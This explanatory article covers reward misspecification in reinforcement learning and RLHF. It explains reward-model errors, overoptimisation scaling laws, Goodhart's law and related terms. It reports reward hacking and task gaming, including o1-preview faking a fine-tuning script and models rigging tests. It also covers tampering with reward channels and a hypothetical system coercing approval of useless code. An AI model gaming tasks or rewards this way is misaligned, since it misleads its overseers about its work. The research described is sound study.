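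Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object that it compares rewards by the distance between their parameters, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite ways. The two sets of results are still compatible, because the learner in Lunar Lander knew everything about the reward except one number, while the learner in the pessimistic theorems has to consider every possible reward function, including those with enormous shaping terms. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the set still includes the true reward. Better models of human behavior are therefore most likely to help designers who already know the general form of the reward.

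### Options the person never had

A human model also includes an assumption about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

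Some of these mistakes lose no reward on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from a short list of options and from a longer one. A robot may assume the long list when the short one is real, or the reverse. Freedman and colleagues proved that whatever reward the robot loses through one of these mistakes, it gains through the opposite one, so the expected loss is zero if both are equally likely. A mistake can increase the reward because the correct belief about the options does not always lead the robot to the best policy, and a wrong belief sometimes brings it closer.

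The worst cases arose when the person lacked the best option and the robot wrongly assumed they had it and also missed some options they did have. In one grid world, a simulated person could choose only between two long paths through lava and picked the slightly less bad one. The robot assumed that shorter paths with less lava had been available, and concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava. Over 24 such trials, the average loss was about 2.1 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's list also included all the person's real options, the average was about 0.2. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

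These trials used randomly generated lists, and the median loss was zero in every category. But the robot again learned a very inaccurate reward when the simulated person had a more realistic bias, considering only paths that ended at the goal.

### Where a reward model's errors come from

RLHF has a human model too. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, describe the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

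P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

An option that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance. This is Boltzmann rationality with only two options. Developers train the reward model to give scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The form of this model, which gives each answer a single score, may be wrong. Suppose that 70 percent of annotators prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A. No scores can produce this pattern, because A would have to score higher than itself. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50 percent preference for each pair, however many comparisons developers collect.

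Using one reward for many people is a similar mistake. If 60 percent of annotators always prefer short answers and 40 percent always prefer detailed ones, a shared reward predicts that each annotator will choose the short answer 60 percent of the time, though none of them does. Researchers have proposed models that give each annotator a separate reliability setting or a personal reward. Liu and colleagues note that someone still has to decide whether the target is an average preference, a group's preference or an individual's.

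Even if the model has the right form, the judgements it is trained on may be poor. If annotators mistake a confident tone for accuracy, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still reward confident tone instead of accuracy. More comparisons from the same annotators would only reinforce this error.

The judgements may also be sound but too few, so that the reward model scores unfamiliar answers badly, a failure often called misgeneralisation. As the language model is trained to get higher scores, it produces answers that were rare or absent in the original comparisons, and the reward model may score these less accurately than the old ones. More data helps, but it has to include these new kinds of answers.

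In the statistical sense, a model is misspecified only when its form is wrong. AI safety researchers may call the reward misspecified in all of these cases, because it departs from what people want. This broader use is convenient, but it can obscure which remedy is needed. A richer model would help when annotators disagree, and better-informed annotators would help when judgements are poor. More comparisons mainly help when there were too few.

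### How training magnifies the errors

A small error in a reward model can have a large effect once a language model trains against it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the learned reward into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is the answer's true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that annotators happened to reward, such as a confident tone, and α is the weight on q. RLHF normally penalizes moving away from the original language model, and λ is the strength of that penalty. After training, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ). A smaller λ therefore gives more weight to differences in reward, including those that come only from s.

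In a constructed example, the model can give two answers, which are equally likely at first. Answer A has q = 0.9 and s = 0, and answer B has q = 0.4 and s = 1. With α = 0.6, A gets a reward of 0.54 and B gets 0.64.

| | Probability of B | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| λ = 0.1 | 73% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| λ = 0.02 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

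The reward rises slightly while acceptability falls by more than a third. When α is above two thirds, however, A has the higher reward and the same training raises acceptability, even though the reward still contains the spurious feature.

Real training often helps at first and does harm only later. Adding a third answer, C, with q = 0.1 and s = 0, reproduces this pattern. If all three answers start out equally likely, average acceptability is 0.47. It rises to 0.57 at λ = 0.2, then falls to 0.53 at λ = 0.1 and 0.40 at λ = 0.02. Light training mostly removes C, which the reward correctly scores lowest, while heavier training mostly shifts probability from A to B, which the reward wrongly scores above A.

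### Measurements of over-optimised reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is an early measurement of this pattern. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies. This let them check the gold score at any point.

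The gold score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. The formula implies that the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level by the time d is about 2.7 times as large.

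Larger language models gained less from the training, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones. The penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from it. In this experiment, a stronger penalty seems to have worked much like stopping training earlier.

Because the gold model always applies the same standard, disagreement between annotators and lapses of judgement do not affect these results. The decline must have other causes, such as too little data or proxies that are too small. Training on real people's judgements could add further errors, which this method would not detect.

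Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but this does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Direct preference optimisation still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, as Liu and colleagues explain, which makes these results less surprising.

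Earlier studies often relied on a reward model without examining how much optimisation its training data could support. To address this, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the distance the language model moves as separate budgets.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a standard reward model gives a single score without showing how uncertain that score is. One remedy is to train several reward models and lower the score of any answer on which they disagree. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the paper's formula takes the average score and subtracts the variance of the scores divided by 2λ. In the two-answer example with λ = 0.1, A would come out ahead if B's scores had a variance above 0.02 and A's had none.

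This works only if the reward models disagree where they are wrong, and Hahami and colleagues note earlier findings that groups of reward models can share the same failures. If all the models learned from annotators who trusted a confident tone, they would probably all score B higher, and the correction would still rank B first.

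## How does it differ from reward hacking, specification gaming, outer misalignment and Goodhart's law?

The boat race fits all five terms, which is partly why people use them interchangeably. But each term refers to a different part of what went wrong, and many cases fit only some of them.

| Term | What it describes | In the boat race |
|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | A fault in the reward | The score rewards hitting targets, not finishing |
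| Reward hacking (usual current sense) | Behaviour that exploits the fault | The agent circles in the lagoon |
| Specification gaming | Behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but not its purpose | The agent gets a high score without racing |
| Outer misalignment | A diagnosis that the training objective is at fault, not what the system learned from it | The agent learned to score well, but the score was the wrong objective |
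| Goodhart's law | What optimisation tends to do to a measure | The score was a fair sign of good racing until an agent maximised it |

### How "reward hacking" changed its meaning

"Reward hacking" once meant a cause of misspecified rewards and now usually means a result of them. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed it, alongside side effects, as one of two broad mechanisms that produce wrong objectives. They described a designer writing an objective with an easy solution that maximises it but defeats its purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. They traced such objectives to six sources, including Goodhart's law and goals that sensors can only partly observe. In 2022, Pan and colleagues instead treated misspecification as the cause, defining reward hacking as an agent exploiting gaps in a misspecified reward.

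The reversal was incomplete, because Amodei and colleagues also called the agent's tricks "reward hacks". In an older use, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Hutter in 2005, the term meant an agent taking control of its own reward signal. Researchers now usually call this wireheading.

### Hackable rewards and hacked ones

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the total true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

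J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or leaves it, because a set of rooms that scores higher on this proxy never contains fewer rooms than a set that scores lower.

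That proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60 percent of the time and does nothing else, so it earns 0.6 on both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

The main theorem generalises this. If the agent can make any small change to the probabilities of its actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, and when two linear functions point in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. However, if the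 agent has only a finite list of policies, and at least two behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Almost any gap between the two rewards therefore makes the proxy hackable in principle, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling or potential-based shaping. But the definition only requires that, among all possible policies, some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Training may never produce that change, as with the harmless proxies in Pan and colleagues' experiments. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to find. In Skalse and colleagues' example, an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change along the way. They concede that their definition may be too strict, and suggest ignoring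 small losses or weighting policies by how likely training is to reach them.

### Faulty sensors and tampering

A reward can also go wrong between the reward function and the agent. Everitt and colleagues write the reward the agent observes in state s as R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)), where R is the true reward and C_s is the function that corrupts it in that state. Their examples include a robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, an agent that hijacks its reward channel, and the boat race, which they label "reward misspecification".

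The same formula describes all these cases, but they may need different fixes. A waterproof sensor would fix the shower problem without any change to the reward function. A perfect sensor would not have helped in the boat race, because the score itself was misleading.

Everitt and colleagues also proved that if any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee less than half the worst possible regret, which is the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. A robot might ignore the reward it gets in the shower and bake cakes instead, but it has no way to check whether the reward for cakes is the corrupt one. The researchers recommend giving agents information about states other than the one they are in, for instance through occasional careful evaluations by people. This could help in the boat race too, since anyone watching would see that the boat was not racing.

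Some researchers distinguish "reward tampering" from reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects.

### Cheating after training

People now also use the term "reward hacking" when a trained language model cheats on a task that a user describes in words. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this "task gaming" and distinguishes it from "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour because it scores well. In one example of task gaming, the evaluation organisation METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. When o1-preview failed, it made the script copy a reference model and add random noise to its weights to simulate fine-tuning.

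The two often occur together, for example when a model learns to rig software tests because training rewarded passing them. But a reward model that slightly over-rewards the word "genuinely" can change how a language model writes without making it cheat at anything. Models can also learn to cheat more from training that labels every outcome correctly, or from training on documents about reward hacking. The boat race is a case of misspecified-reward exploitation only, because nobody described a task to the agent.

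Definitions of misspecification can also refer to the user's request. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) applies the term to rewards for behaviour that differs from or contradicts "the intent of the input query".

Counting how often a finished model cheats does not reveal what reward produced the behaviour. A high rate might come from a misspecified training reward, which better tests during training would address. It might also come from a correct reward that encouraged persistence, which then carried over to impossible tasks. For that case, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests making models more willing to admit defeat.

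### Specification gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without bringing about the intended result. The definition is not limited to reinforcement learning, and also covers a student who copies homework answers. They had collected around 60 examples from AI. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and got a reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, but it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

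They attribute such behaviour to misspecification of the task, which includes the training environment as well as the reward, rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, because its designers had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. Correcting the simulator might fix this without any change to the reward. Specification gaming can therefore happen even when the reward function is adequate for the world the designer had in mind.

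Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat race failure to bad reward shaping, since the rewards for hitting targets were not potential-based. OpenAI's description suggests that the designer would instead have to add a reward for finishing. If the targets were the only source of reward, making those rewards potential-based would give every policy the same total reward, and the agent would have nothing to learn from.

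A post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, helps to locate such faults. Analytics India Magazine reports that the post distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wishes for), the design specification (the blueprint developers use to build the system) and the revealed specification (what the system's behaviour shows). In the boat race, the ideal was to win and the design was to maximise the score. The agent's behaviour closely matched the design, so the mismatch was between the ideal and the design, as it is in reward misspecification. If the agent had failed to learn to score, the mismatch would have been between the design and the behaviour.

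### Outer misalignment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced a similar division in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) for systems that develop their own objectives during training. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means that the trained system's own objective matches the training objective. Outer misalignment is therefore close to objective misspecification, and some texts treat it as a synonym for reward misspecification. The word "outer" distinguishes it from inner misalignment, which can occur even when the training objective is correct.

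Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not, so it competently pursues the wrong goal. DeepMind (2022) stresses that this can happen even with a correct specification. In its example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert that knew the order was present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and lost reward.

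A boat-racing agent could fail in the same way. If every training race ended beside a red buoy, an agent rewarded only for finishing might learn to seek red buoys. Training on courses with buoys in other places might help, but rewriting the reward would not.

Alex Turner objected to the whole scheme in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). The scheme requires a reward that is right even under extreme optimisation, and then a system that pursues exactly that reward. Turner argues that neither is necessary, because a reward is a tool for shaping what a system learns and doesn't have to express the goal. Sorg's fishing agents support part of this, since they did best with a reward that differed from the designer's. But even if the scheme is a poor plan for building a system, it can help to diagnose a failure. The boat circled because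 the score reinforced circling, and a designer would need to know that to fix it.

Rohin Shah also questioned the diagnosis in *Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused* (2023). Suppose programmers reward an AI system for useful changes to their code, and judge every change correctly during training. After deployment, the system forces people to approve useless changes. Every reward it received in training was correct, so the failure looks inner. But the reward depends on human approval, so the useless changes would have been rewarded too, which makes the failure also look outer.

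One reply is to state the situations in which the reward has to be correct. In Shah's example, the system's reward was correct for the training cases but misspecified for the world it later acted in. Alice's reward in Lavaland needs the same clarification, because it was adequate on every training map but not on maps with lava.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The law describes what happens to a measure when people or machines optimise it, even if the measure was a good one until then.

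As MIRI's *New paper* (2018) explains, Garrabrant had earlier identified four mechanisms:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck.
- **Extremal:** the proxy follows the goal over the usual range but not beyond it, like the straight line that fitted well between 0 and 1 and failed at 2.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal rise together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain.
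- **Adversarial:** someone with other goals manipulates the proxy.

The boat race seems to combine the extremal and causal mechanisms. Players normally hit targets as they raced, but hitting them did not itself move the boat towards the finish.

The regressional mechanism can operate without a harmful misspecification. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and luck, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. On average, half of the top scorer's lead is luck, so the winner will probably be worse than their score suggests, but choosing the top scorer is still the best decision available.

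### When an incomplete proxy does unbounded harm

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that harm is inevitable under certain conditions. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, a robot that keeps raising the included attributes must eventually lower the others.

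A constructed example has two attributes, x and y, whose sum cannot exceed zero. The person's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each attribute matters more as it gets scarcer. The proxy includes only x.

| x | y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 6 | −6 | −403.4 |

The robot helps at first and then does more and more harm. The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction be either impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns can ensure the first condition. The second matters because if y could not go below −1, the robot would leave the person no worse off than at the start. The boat race has a similar lower limit, since the agent can do no worse than lose.

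The proof also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining by regularly updating the proxy to cover what currently matters most, as long as the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a fixed reward must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. They find that a reward that depends only on outcomes needs at least D/p bits, where p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as the required level of safety rises above what an agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward.

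The size of this bound depends heavily on the assumptions. It is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, when the required value is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and p is one in a million. In the paper's example of a coding agent, it is millions of terabytes or more, because specifying a single safe outcome is assumed to take terabytes. The basic theorem also assumes that the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for another, though an extension allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward.

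Marklund and colleagues also proved that, under a mild condition, a designer with even a little information about the true reward can construct a proxy that improves on uninformed behaviour, if the agent optimises it only weakly. The proof shows that a suitable limit on optimisation exists, but not how to find it.
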